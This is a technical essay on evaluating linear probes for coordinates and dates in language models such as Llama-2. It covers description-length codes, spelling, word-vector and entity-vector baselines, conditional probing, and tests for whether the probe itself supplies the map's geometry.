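The obvious method, sending the weights first and then the labels, can be wasteful, as Blier and Ollivier (2018) show in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as sending the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, without any model. Voita and Titov use two codes that need fewer bits.

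The variational code sends each weight only as precisely as necessary. The sender and receiver first agree on a prior distribution α over the weights. Training produces a second distribution β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for the others.

variational code length = KL(β‖α) + average over β of Σ −log₂ p(label | activation)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(β‖α) is the number of bits needed to describe the weights, and the remaining bits account for the errors. A weight that keeps its prior distribution adds no bits. If both distributions are bell curves with the same centre, narrowing a weight to an eighth of its prior width adds 2.3 bits. Training minimizes the sum, so it favours changing a weight's distribution only when that saves more bits on the errors than it adds.

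The online code, also known as the prequential code, doesn't send the weights at all. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's architecture, training procedure and random seed. The sender transmits a small first block of labels, treating all K possible labels as equally likely. Both sides then train the same probe on this block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in the same way. If t₁, t₂ and so on are the numbers of labels sent by the end of each block,

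online code length = t₁ log₂ K + Σᵢ −log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. Voita and Titov end their blocks at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, roughly doubling each time until they reach the full dataset.

Every block is a held-out test, because the probe predicts the labels before training on them. A probe that needs many examples predicts badly in the early blocks, which makes the code longer. Voita and Titov estimate how much of the online code length is due to the probe itself by subtracting the length of the whole dataset when encoded with the final probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls this difference the regret and describes it as a penalty for the model's complexity.

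### The part-of-speech experiment again

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives accuracies in percent and code lengths in kilobits (thousands of bits) for 950,028 training words.

| Activations | Accuracy: real | Control | Variational code: real | Control | Online code: real | Control |
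|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

On the first contextual layer, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the online code is more than five times as long for the random tags (0.54 bits per word) as for the real tags (0.10). On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but their code is still much longer.

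The variational code partly shows why, because training it removes inputs and hidden units that save fewer bits than they take to describe. On the first layer, the probe for the real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for the random tags kept 272 and 260. Hewitt and Liang, by contrast, had to search by hand for a small enough hidden layer.

Voita and Titov then tested ten probe settings, varying the number of the probe's hidden layers (one or two) and their size (50 to 1,000 units). On the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the control tags than for the real tags in eight of the ten settings, but the real tags always had the shorter code. On the model's first layer, the online code for the real tags stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits. Voita and Titov conclude that measuring description length makes it unnecessary to search for probe settings.

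This is true of the rankings but not of the size of the gap. The control code on the first layer ranged from 477 to 790 kilobits and was longest for the smallest probes, which have the least room to store random tags. Depending on the probe, it was 5.4 to 8.8 times as long as the real code.

ELMo's first layer also ranked above its second by code length in every setting. Selectivity had given the opposite ranking, but the later comparison by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues also ranked the first layer higher. Accuracy is less reliable here because which layer scored higher depended on the probe's random seed.

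Random tags can be compressed because each word keeps its tag throughout, so the probe can learn it once and use it many times. A code that gave every tag the same probability would take about 5,100 kilobits, ten times as many as the control code on the first layer. Blier and Ollivier prove that compression is practically impossible without such repetition. If every label is an independent, uniform draw, the chance that any code saves more than 11 bits on the whole dataset is below one in a thousand. The same holds for arbitrary coordinates given to places that occur only once.

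### Turning coordinates into bits

No one appears to have published a description length for coordinates or dates. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024), for example, fits ridge probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's world places for models of many sizes and scores them by held-out R². The method still tends to be applied to categories, such as the three-valued features of speech sounds in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025). *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) states that the method requires categorical labels, so it leaves out a probe that predicts distances.

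The formulas above assume a fixed list of labels, but the same principle applies to continuous values such as coordinates. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald gives the standard code for regression, in which the model predicts a bell curve instead of a single number. For a coordinate probe, the curve is centred on the predicted latitude, and its variance v is the expected squared error of that prediction.

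A bell curve gives a probability density, and a density isn't a probability. To get one, the sender and receiver have to fix a resolution δ, such as 0.01 degrees, and transmit latitudes only to that precision. A latitude then costs

½ log₂(2πv) + (error)² / (2v ln 2) − log₂ δ bits

If v equals the mean squared error, the average cost is ½ log₂(2πe × mean squared error) − log₂ δ. Guessing the mean latitude every time has the same cost, with the variance of the latitudes in place of the mean squared error. Subtracting one from the other gives

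bits saved per place and coordinate = ½ log₂(1/(1 − R²))

The formula gives a saving of 0.5 bits for an R² of 0.5 and 1.7 bits for an R² of 0.91. Each bit saved halves the typical error. By this formula, Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes on Llama-2-7B save about 1.5 bits per coordinate for world places, 1.1 bits for the year of death of historical figures, and 0.2 bits for places in New York.

The resolution cancels out of the number of bits saved, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes for comparisons between models in general, but not out of the compression ratio. If latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, guessing the mean takes 13.3 bits per place at a resolution of 0.01 degrees. A probe with an R² of 0.9 reduces this to 11.7, a compression ratio of 1.14. At a resolution of one degree, the same probe has a ratio of 1.33. Voita and Titov report compression ratios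 alongside their code lengths, but for coordinates a researcher should report bits saved.

Memorizing arbitrary latitudes doesn't shorten the description, because the probe's weights take more bits to send than they save. *Extending the Use of MDL for High-Dimensional Problems* (2022) uses the rule that a weight fitted to n data points takes about ½ log₂ n bits to send, which is 7.5 bits for 31,668 places. The 4,096 weights for latitude therefore take about 30,600 bits. On arbitrary latitudes, an unpenalized probe explains about 13% of the training variance, which saves only 3,200 bits. A probe that explains 91% of the training variance in the true latitudes saves 55,000 bits. The rule is only rough here, because it assumes far fewer weights than data points.

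### An illustrative online code for 32,000 places

Suppose a linear probe with unlimited data would reach an R² of 0.9 for latitude on two language models. It needs only the 100 strongest components of the activation in one model and 400 in the other. The probe is fitted without a regularization penalty. The latitudes of the first 500 places are sent using a code that always predicts the mean, and each later block contains as many places as all the earlier blocks combined.

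The values in the table are calculated from the held-out formulas for Gaussian features, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that v matches the probe's true error on each new block. Negative numbers are bits lost compared with guessing the mean.

| Places in block | Trained on | 100 weights: true R² | Bits saved, true | Bits saved, arbitrary | 400 weights: true R² | Bits saved, true | Bits saved, arbitrary |
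|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | – | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.875 | 750 | −81 | 0.496 | 247 | −583 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.889 | 1,585 | −76 | 0.833 | 1,292 | −369 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.895 | 3,248 | −74 | 0.875 | 3,000 | −322 |
| 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.897 | 6,571 | −73 | 0.889 | 6,340 | −304 |
| 8,000 | 8,000 | 0.899 | 13,215 | −73 | 0.895 | 12,992 | −296 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 0.899 | 26,503 | −72 | 0.897 | 26,283 | −292 |
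| Total | | | 51,872 | −449 | | 50,154 | −2,167 |

By the last block, the two probes have practically the same R², so an ordinary held-out test couldn't distinguish them. The online code can, because the probe with 100 weights has learned most of what it needs from the first 500 places. The other probe learns more slowly at first, which adds 1,718 bits to its code length, or 5.7 bits for each of its 300 extra weights. This is close to the 7.5 bits per weight that the rule for sending weights would give, although the online code sends no weights.

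The faster probe's relative advantage shrinks as the dataset grows. After 4,000 places, the slower probe has saved 19% fewer bits than the faster one, but after 32,000 it has saved only 3% fewer. Half the places are in the last block, so with a large dataset the total is little more than the final R² expressed in bits. The savings in each block are more informative than the total, so researchers should report them.

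Subtracting the arbitrary column from the true one would give 52,321 bits for both probes, because the effect of overfitting cancels, as it does in Liétard and colleagues' probe error reduction. The right comparison is again with guessing the mean.

### An exact code for ridge probes

A ridge probe doesn't need blocks. Blier and Ollivier note that the variational code is as short as its prior allows when β is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution that probability theory assigns to the weights once the labels are known. For most networks nobody can compute the posterior. For a linear probe with Gaussian errors, and a Gaussian prior of variance v/λ on each weight, it is a bell curve centred on the ridge solution. With means subtracted, the code length for n places is

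(n/2) log₂(2πv) + (squared errors + λ × squared weights) / (2v ln 2) + ½ Σ log₂(1 + s²/λ) − n log₂ δ

The second term contains the quantity that ridge regression minimizes. The third term counts the bits needed to encode the weights precisely enough, and it depends on the same s² values, one per direction, that determine the effective degrees of freedom. A direction adds 3.3 bits when s² is 100λ, half a bit when s² equals λ, and almost nothing when s² is λ/100.

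In the example with four places and λ = 4, the ridge probe reached a training R² of 0.57 on meaningless latitudes. When v is fitted separately for each code, and the mean takes up one degree of freedom, the probe shortens the first two terms by 1.2 bits, but the third term adds 1.7 bits. The code is therefore longer with the probe than without it, as it should be when the latitudes are meaningless. This calculation requires only one fit and doesn't depend on the order of the places, but it depends on the Gaussian assumptions and doesn't show how quickly the probe learns.

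### What can distort the code

The predicted variance, v, is the easiest thing to get wrong. A probe fits its training places better than new ones, so a v computed from training errors is too small, and the code needs many bits for the larger errors on new places. With this v, the probe with 400 weights in the second block of the table would add about 7,400 bits instead of saving 247. If the probe has enough weights to fit its training places perfectly, v is zero and the code is infinitely long. Grünwald gives a similar example with coin tosses, in which a predictor fitted only to zeros assigns probability zero to a one, so encoding a single one takes infinitely many bits.

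The remedy is to estimate v from leave-one-out errors on the places already sent. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) does something similar for classifiers. It uses each new batch first to score the network, then to correct its confidence, and finally to train it.

A bell curve may be the wrong shape for a probe's errors even if its variance is right. If a probe places most cities within a few hundred kilometres but confuses a few with namesakes on another continent, those few can dominate the total description length. An error of five standard deviations adds 18 bits, more than ten times what an average place saves at an R² of 0.9. A distribution with heavier tails would suit such errors better. *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes* (Grünwald and de Rooij) shows that when the assumed distribution is wrong, an online code can need more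 or fewer extra bits for learning than other codes do.

The early blocks can also lengthen the total code. Blier and Ollivier trained a large image network that predicted better than uniform guessing after 1,000 images, but its total code took 5,000 images to make up for its earlier bad predictions. With Voita and Titov's block sizes, a coordinate probe with 4,096 weights would start with 0.1% of the world places, or about 32, and would do very badly. Choosing λ again for each block, using only the places already sent, largely prevents this. Blier and Ollivier instead switch between models as the data accumulate.

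The order of the places matters too. If the list is sorted by country, each block tests the probe on countries absent from earlier blocks, which is a different and much harder task. A random order avoids this, but Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that code lengths on small datasets vary a lot between random orders, so they average over several samples.

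Related names should stay together here too, as in cross-validation. By the last block of a shuffled New York list, the sender has already transmitted about half the buildings in each complex, so the rest take fewer bits to send. Shuffling whole complexes and keeping each one within a single block avoids this.

Code lengths can only be compared fairly at the same dataset size. Whitney and colleagues measured code lengths for parts of speech on ELMo's layers. With 461 examples, the context-free word vectors had the shortest code, 12% shorter than that of the first contextual layer. With 474,838 examples, the first contextual layer's code was 43% shorter than that of the word vectors. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target for the probe instead, and measuring how many examples or extra bits it needs to reach that target. In the illustrative example, the probe with 100 weights reaches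 an R² of 0.87 after about 430 places, and the one with 400 weights after about 1,730. Adding more places to the list doesn't change these numbers.

For MLP probes, the variational code may be a poor estimate of description length. Blier and Ollivier got 22.2 kilobits with the variational code and 4.1 with the online code on handwritten digits, and 89.0 and 45.3 on CIFAR-10. Voita and Titov found that the two codes agreed well, and suspect that the gap in the earlier work came from the particular variational method it used. A long variational code is therefore weak evidence that a regularity is missing. The online code is also easier to run, since it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

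### Why a short code is not yet a map

A short code shows that the activations and the coordinates are linked by a regularity that the probe can learn in few bits, such as country membership. Knowing only the country gives the R² of 0.96, which saves 2.3 bits per coordinate, or about 74,000 bits of latitude for 32,000 places. Encoding the average latitudes of roughly 250 countries and territories, at 7.5 bits each, takes less than 2,000 bits. A model that represented only the country of each place, and nothing else about its location, could therefore give a shorter code than any of the language models that Gurnee and Tegmark probed.

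The regularity needn't come from the language model's training either. Like Hewitt and Liang, Voita and Titov tested a version of ELMo with random context layers. For parts of speech, the online code was 462 kilobits with the word vectors alone, 294 with the first random layer, and 192 with the first trained layer. Random layers have learned no grammar, but they mix information about neighbouring words into each activation, and this was enough for about 62% of the saving. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes a related distinction, describing what its online code measures as compression that depends on the learning algorithm, "not semantic or representation-level information".

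## Running the same probe on simpler inputs

ELMo's random layers shortened the code for parts of speech although they had learned no grammar. A control task can't detect this kind of help from the layers, because it changes the labels and keeps the activations. The opposite control keeps the true coordinates and gives the probe a simpler input. If a probe that receives only the letters of a place's name reaches an R² of 0.6, then an R² of 0.88 from a language model's activations is an improvement of 0.28.

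Each simpler input leaves out a different part of what a language model does with a name.

| Input to the probe | What it contains | What a higher score from the language model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of a model with random weights | The name's tokens, mixed at random | Training matters, and not only the architecture |
| The trained model's input embeddings | What training stored about each token separately | Processing the name as a whole adds something |
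| Letter sequences of the name | Spelling | The model supplies something that the probe couldn't learn from spelling |
| Static word vectors, averaged over the name | Which words each word of the name occurs with | The model does more than average the associations of separate words |
| Static vector for the identified entity | Which words that particular place or person occurs with | The model does more than identify the entity and look up its associations |

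### Models with random weights

A network with random weights keeps different names distinct and tends to give similar inputs similar activations, so a probe can use much of the information in the input.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) made this point against Gurnee and Tegmark in *Position* by producing a rough world map from an untrained network. They used the places in Gurnee and Tegmark's world set that lie in the ten top-ranked football countries. The input for each place included its latitude and longitude, with a few degrees of noise, among many random values. They passed these inputs through a random hidden layer and trained a ridge probe on the result. The experiment shows that a probe can recover coordinates after they pass through a random layer. It doesn't show that an untrained language model would produce a map, because such a model receives only the tokens of a name.

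Altmeyer and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that Llama-2's training text very probably contained coordinates, or words that correlate strongly with them. That is plausible, but a model that picked up coordinates from its training text has still learned something that a random model lacks. Their argument works better against their main target, the idea that a map demonstrates human-like understanding, than against the claim that the map exists.

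Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, ran a fairer test, though on grammar. They compared an untrained LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time, with LSTMs trained on language modeling, translation and two other tasks. The annotated data had about 50,000 sentences. When the MLP probes trained on the whole training portion, the untrained network scored only 3 points below the best trained one on parts of speech, but 8 points below on supertags, a set of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours.

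With 1% of the probe's training sentences, the best trained model lost 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags, while the untrained network fell below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe had been memorizing which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. They checked by training probes to name the neighbouring words, and the untrained network did better at this than any trained one. So a small gap between a trained and an untrained model may only mean that the probe had plenty of examples. Repeating the comparison with fewer examples can help check this.

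Whole place names rarely recur, but parts of them do. Many names in the United States set begin with "Iowa's", and a random network may leave a recognisable trace of that word in the last token's activation. The probe can learn from the training places which location to predict for names with that trace. We should therefore expect a random language model to score above zero on real places too, as the random model of Manhattan's intersections did.

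Vector length also affects a classifier's accuracy. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, turned sentences into vectors by passing pretrained word vectors through random networks, then trained a linear classifier on them. Over ten tasks, the best random method was on average only 1.7 points behind InferSent, an encoder that learns from a large set of annotated sentence pairs. For classifying questions by type, the accuracies were 81.5% with a plain average of 300-number word vectors, 88.8% with a random projection to 4,096 numbers, and 90.8% with an InferSent vector of the same length. Training the encoder therefore seems to add about 9 points when compared with the plain average, but only 2 when compared with random vectors as long as InferSent's.

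Wieting and Kiela conclude that a baseline should have as many dimensions as the representation it is compared with. Enlarging the baseline with a random projection alone adds little for a linear probe. If the researcher projects the word vectors and then averages them, each of the 4,096 resulting numbers is a weighted sum of the 300 numbers in the original average, and the probe could already form any such sum. The procedure therefore needs a nonlinear step, such as taking the largest value across the words. Alternatively, the researcher can shorten the language model's activations to match the baseline.

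### Control functions and conditional probing

The control functions of Pimentel and colleagues are a formal version of this kind of comparison. If c is the function that replaces an activation with something less informative, the gain is

gain = H(tag | c(activation)) − H(tag | activation)

They estimate both terms with the cross-entropy of a trained probe. For English parts of speech, the probe had 0.39 bits of uncertainty left with fastText word vectors and 0.23 with multilingual BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. When the baseline was instead vectors that encode only the word's identity, 0.64 bits were left, and BERT's apparent gain more than doubled to 0.41 bits.

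In six of the eleven languages, the gain over fastText was slightly negative, the lowest being −0.13 bits in Turkish. A true gain can't be negative, because c only discards information, so the BERT probes in those languages must have fallen further short of the best possible predictions than the fastText probes did. In practice, the comparison measures how easily a probe can use each input as well as what the input contains.

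Pimentel and colleagues point out that, with perfect probes, the gain over a simpler input would equal the information that a sentence provides about a tag beyond the word itself. This is a fact about English, so we would learn nothing about the model from it. For places, the gain of any activation over spelling would be zero, because mutual information does not depend on how hard it is to get from a name to a location.

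Subtracting two separate scores has another weakness. Hewitt and colleagues imagine an activation that encodes the part of speech only for ambiguous words. Most words aren't ambiguous, so a probe on this activation would do worse than one on the word vector, and the difference would be negative. Yet the activation contains exactly what the word vector lacks. Conditional probing, the method they used to compare ELMo's layers, avoids this:

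conditional gain = score(baseline and activation together) − score(baseline alone)

The first probe receives both the baseline and the activation, so its score doesn't drop if the activation lacks information that the baseline already provides. The second probe receives the baseline with zeros in place of the activation, which keeps the two probes the same size.

In the twelve-layer model RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the portion already available from the word embeddings fades. For sentiment and the names of people and organisations, the two methods showed the same trend across layers.

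### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg adds an upper reference point. Let T be the coordinate or date, I the full input, and O a restricted part or description of the input, which the researcher should choose before looking at any probe scores. The floor is the best R² that anyone could reach from O, and the ceiling is the best from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

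Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in T once O is known, and E is its average over inputs. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. The normalized score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

normalized score = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

It is 1 at the ceiling, 0 at the floor, and negative below the floor.

The ceiling matters when the data change. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, and probed them for the studies' total precision. When the simulated data became noisier, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The normalized score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The conditional gain roughly halved, which on its own would have wrongly suggested that the model's internal representation had got worse.

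### What spelling predicts

For Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets, O is a count of every sequence of two to four characters in the name. "Iowa" contains "Io", "ow", "wa", "Iow", "owa" and "Iowa". Garg trained ridge regression, an MLP and two versions of gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) on these counts. Garg then chose among the four using a validation portion of the training data, and used the held-out names only for the final score.

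The comparison is fair only if the floor uses the same names and split as the probe. Garg used the original split and checked that all 186,669 strings matched what Llama-2 had received, including rewritten names such as "Iowa's Dallas County". Leaving out the added state would have made the floor too low. The table gives the published linear probes' scores and the floors with their 95% intervals.

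| Dataset | Probe R², 7B | Normalized, 7B | Probe R², 70B | Normalized, 70B | Spelling floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.61 (0.59 to 0.62) |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.46 (0.44 to 0.48) |
| New York City places | 0.22 | −0.17 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.33 (0.29 to 0.37) |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 (0.59 to 0.62) |
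| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.16 (0.05 to 0.28) |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) |

For world places and Llama-2-7B, the normalized score is

(0.881 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.271 / 0.39 ≈ 0.70

When the ceiling is 1, this equals 1 − (1 − probe R²)/(1 − floor). This is Liétard and colleagues' probe error reduction, computed with squared errors and with a spelling predictor replacing the one trained on permuted coordinates. The Llama-2-7B probe's mean squared error is therefore 70% lower than the spelling predictor's.

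Garg set the ceiling to 1 because it can't be estimated here. Working out where a place is from its name requires knowledge of geography, which a decoder can't get from the probe's training data. Since 1 is the highest possible value, using it can only make a positive normalized score too low. With a ceiling of 0.95, the 0.70 would become 0.80. The floor may be too low, which would make the normalized score too high, because a better decoder might get more out of the spelling. A floor of 0.70 would reduce the score to 0.60. The normalized scores are therefore approximate, and for New York it is safer to compare the raw scores.

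The formal definition also has a conceptual problem, because the letter sequences of a name nearly always determine the name. The floor would then be about as high as the ceiling, leaving almost no headroom. Garg acknowledges that the letter sequences and the name contain the same information in principle, and treats the floor as what a decoder can learn from spelling with the probe's own training data. This baseline is sensible, but it depends on the decoder and the number of training names, and would probably rise with a longer list.

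For places in the world and in the United States, the language model clearly supplies far more information than spelling does. Spelling alone predicts dates surprisingly well. A name like "Blanche of Castile" suggests a different era from "Carl Sagan", and a headline about "socially distanced" pilgrims almost certainly isn't from 2012. The floor for songs, films and books is low, possibly because all the works of one artist or author are on the same side of the split. This floor is also uncertain, but that has little effect on the normalized score for Llama-2-7B, which stays between 0.71 and 0.78 across the floor's interval.

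New York is the exception. Llama-2-7B scores below the floor, and Llama-2-70B's 0.36 lies within the floor's interval. Many of the names contain a borough or a number, which may be enough to place them roughly. Garg notes that the larger model's better score, which Gurnee and Tegmark found promising, may only mean that the larger model uses the same cues better.

This removes the evidence for a map of New York but doesn't show that the model has none. The floor could come from a nonlinear decoder, whereas the published probes in the table are linear (although Gurnee and Tegmark's MLP probes did even worse on New York). The last token's activation may also have lost some of the spelling but contain other information about location. Garg proves that, with ideal predictors, the normalized score can understate what a model adds to O but never overstate it. Conditional probing would settle the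 matter by testing whether a probe given both the spelling and the activations does better than one given only the spelling.

Garg reports such a test for a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. The floor used a record of who had placed each disc, ignoring later flips. Adding the model's activations lowered a linear probe's accuracy by 0.001 when it predicted whether a disc was black or white, but raised it by 0.18 when it predicted whether the disc belonged to the player about to move. For New York, the same test would need only the existing activations and the letter counts.

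### Word vectors and the model's own embeddings

Static word vectors, unlike spelling, contain information learned from running text, but the only processing a name receives is averaging. Barenholtz tested three sets of these vectors. On world places, GloVe reached 0.50, Word2Vec 0.56 and fastText 0.59. On year of death, they reached 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57, respectively.

To see what the probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors resemble those of names further east or west. Names in the east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names in the west are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. None of these words names a location, yet the strongest correlations with a coordinate reach 0.45. Removing the directions spanned by country names from the GloVe vectors lowered the probe's R² by about 0.09 for each coordinate. Removing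 directions spanned by random words lowered it by 0.03 for latitude and 0.06 for longitude. Most of the signal remained after the country directions were removed, so it isn't confined to a few obvious terms.

Garg's spelling floors, 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death, are slightly higher than any of these scores. The results aren't strictly comparable, because Garg chose the best of four decoders and used every name, while Barenholtz used ridge regression and had to leave out names with no word in the vocabulary, which were 8% to 15% of the places. Still, a score of about 0.6 doesn't seem to require any knowledge from text. The word vectors may succeed partly because the probe learns where names containing "Iowa" belong, which it could also do with arbitrary codes for words. It would be better to report both baselines than to assume that word vectors score higher.

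The language model's own input embeddings are another static baseline, and they have the advantage of coming from the same training. Gurnee and Tegmark didn't test them because they started from the first layer. For Llama-2-7B, Barenholtz got an R² of 0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude from the embedding of the last token alone. Averaging over all the tokens in the name raised these to 0.53 and 0.60. At layer 24, latitude and longitude both reached 0.88. For year of death, the R² was 0.31 from the last token, 0.52 from the average and 0.78 at layer 24. Access to every token of the name therefore explains only a small part of the model's advantage on places, and the rest depends on processing the tokens together.

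These comparisons used the same split and held-out names for every input, namely the 6,690 places and 7,316 people that GloVe covers. Vector length doesn't explain the gap. When Barenholtz reduced the activations to 300 principal components, Llama-2-7B's scores hardly changed, and Pythia-2.8B's fell only from 0.76 to 0.74 for latitude, from 0.79 to 0.78 for longitude, and from 0.70 to 0.67 for year of death. Both models remained far ahead of the word vectors. The models and word vectors still differ in amount of training text, training objective and architecture, so we can't attribute the remaining gap to any one of these.

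Barenholtz also gave the probe the activations and the static word vectors together. This raised R² by at most 0.01 over the activations alone, so the activations kept almost everything that a linear probe could get from the word vectors. Conditional probing therefore gives nearly the same result as subtracting the word vectors' R² from the activations' R². Llama-2-7B adds about 0.41 to GloVe's R² for latitude, 0.35 for longitude and 0.28 for year of death.

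Barenholtz used a linear map to predict the activations from the static vectors, then subtracted the prediction. This removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but the probe's R² on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39 for coordinates, and from 0.78 to about 0.3 for year of death. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference. Most of what the probe uses in Llama-2 can therefore be linearly predicted from word associations, though this could be because the activations and the static vectors both reveal the country or century.

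### Vectors for identified entities

An average of word vectors can't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, and it represents St. Peter's Basilica as a blend of "St", "Peter's" and "Basilica". A probe on these averages may therefore do badly because they don't identify the place, even if word associations would be enough to locate it once identified. To separate these two problems, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a vector of 300 numbers for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts each vector to predict the words around links to its article and the other articles linked with it. Like GloVe's vectors, these are static, but each represents a single place or person.

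They exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. Every probe in the table was trained and scored only on those entities, with 5,984 places and 4,707 figures held out.

| Input | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Median error, km | Year of death R² | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 | 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
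| Wikipedia2Vec, entities | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The two Wikipedia2Vec rows share a corpus and a training method, so the difference between them is a good estimate of how much identifying the entity helps. The difference is 0.18 for latitude, 0.13 for longitude and 0.15 for year of death. On year of death, the entity vectors are statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B. On places, they score about 0.11 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.24.

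The absolute scores are somewhat inflated for every input, because entities that have a vector are easier to predict. When Barenholtz trained the Llama-2-7B probe on all the places, it scored about 0.9 on held-out places with an entity vector and 0.7 on those without. The gap was similar for the other inputs, so they can still be compared fairly.

Entity vectors and Pythia-2.8B have almost the same R² on places, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² depends on squared errors, so the worst predictions affect it most. Pythia must therefore put most places closer to their true locations while getting a minority badly wrong. Llama-2-7B's median error of 758 kilometres is less than a third of the entity vectors' 2,448. Showing that a static baseline matches a language model therefore requires comparing median error as well as R².

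The entity vectors are a poor comparison for a language model because they come with the entity already identified, while the model has to identify the place or person from a few tokens. They also come from Wikipedia, the source of the world dataset. Barenholtz accepts both points and calls the vectors an "existence proof". They show that once the entity is identified, fixed word associations are enough for most of the probe's score. This is a good reason not to treat a high R² as evidence of anything beyond such associations.

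Even if a probe scores the same on entity vectors as on a language model's activations, the model may contain more than a collection of associations, because two inputs can give the same score for different reasons. Word associations may also have a geographic layout, and a linear probe on the entity vectors produces a recognisable, though blurred, map of the world. Calling these vectors superficial statistics assumes that statistics about words can't amount to a map, which is part of the dispute. A static baseline shows that a probe can recover coordinates without processing context, but it doesn't show whether the layout was in the vectors or came from the probe's training data.

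Llama-2-7B's greater precision on places is the best evidence here that the model adds something beyond the simpler inputs. Larger or newer models may add more, but Barenholtz tested no transformer larger than this one. He attributes most of Llama-2-7B's advantage to putting more places in the right country, which a model could do without representing where the countries are.

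## Testing whether the probe supplies the geometry

A linear probe can produce a map from features that encode only which country each place is in. Gurnee and Tegmark describe this as a hypothetical example, and they expect real language models to have such features. Holding out individual places can't detect this, because every held-out place is in a country that also appears in the probe's training data, so the tests have to remove or move whole countries.

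### Three countries and a fourth

Suppose an activation has just three components, one each for France, Japan and Brazil, and each component is 1 for places in its country and 0 otherwise. A probe trained on thousands of places in these countries learns one latitude for each country (47 for France, 36 for Japan and −10 for Brazil) and one longitude (2, 138 and −53). Each of these values is the probe's constant plus that country's weight.

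If the researcher swaps the coordinates of Japan and Brazil in the training data, the probe's weights for the two countries swap too, and it reproduces the new map just as accurately. Any two of the three countries are equally far apart in the activations, so the activations don't match one map better than the other.

Now suppose the activation contains a flat map instead, in the form of two components u and v that give each place's position in units and an orientation of the model's own. The probe only has to convert them:

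latitude = b₁ + w₁u + w₂v

longitude = b₂ + w₃u + w₄v

This probe has six parameters, and any three places that don't lie on a line determine them. Those parameters can also map any triangle onto any other, so with only three countries the probe could fit the swapped map too, at least for the countries' centres. We need a fourth country to tell the two kinds of activation apart.

With the flat map, the probe places the fourth country correctly without having trained on it. With separate features, the fourth country's component was 0 throughout training, so the probe gives it a weight of 0 and predicts only the constant term. Under a light ridge penalty, the constant is the average location of the training countries, here 24° north and 29° east. If the fourth country is Australia, the prediction is about 12,500 kilometres out. If it is Egypt, the prediction falls inside the country by chance.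 The test therefore needs more than one held-out country, and countries near the middle of the map are poor choices.

### How much the probe would have to learn

Barenholtz's country-average predictor, which puts every place at the centre of its country, has an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than that of any published probe on the world places. He also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for the place's true country, which discards everything the probe had found about location within countries. R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because the replacement also corrected places that the probe had put in the wrong country.

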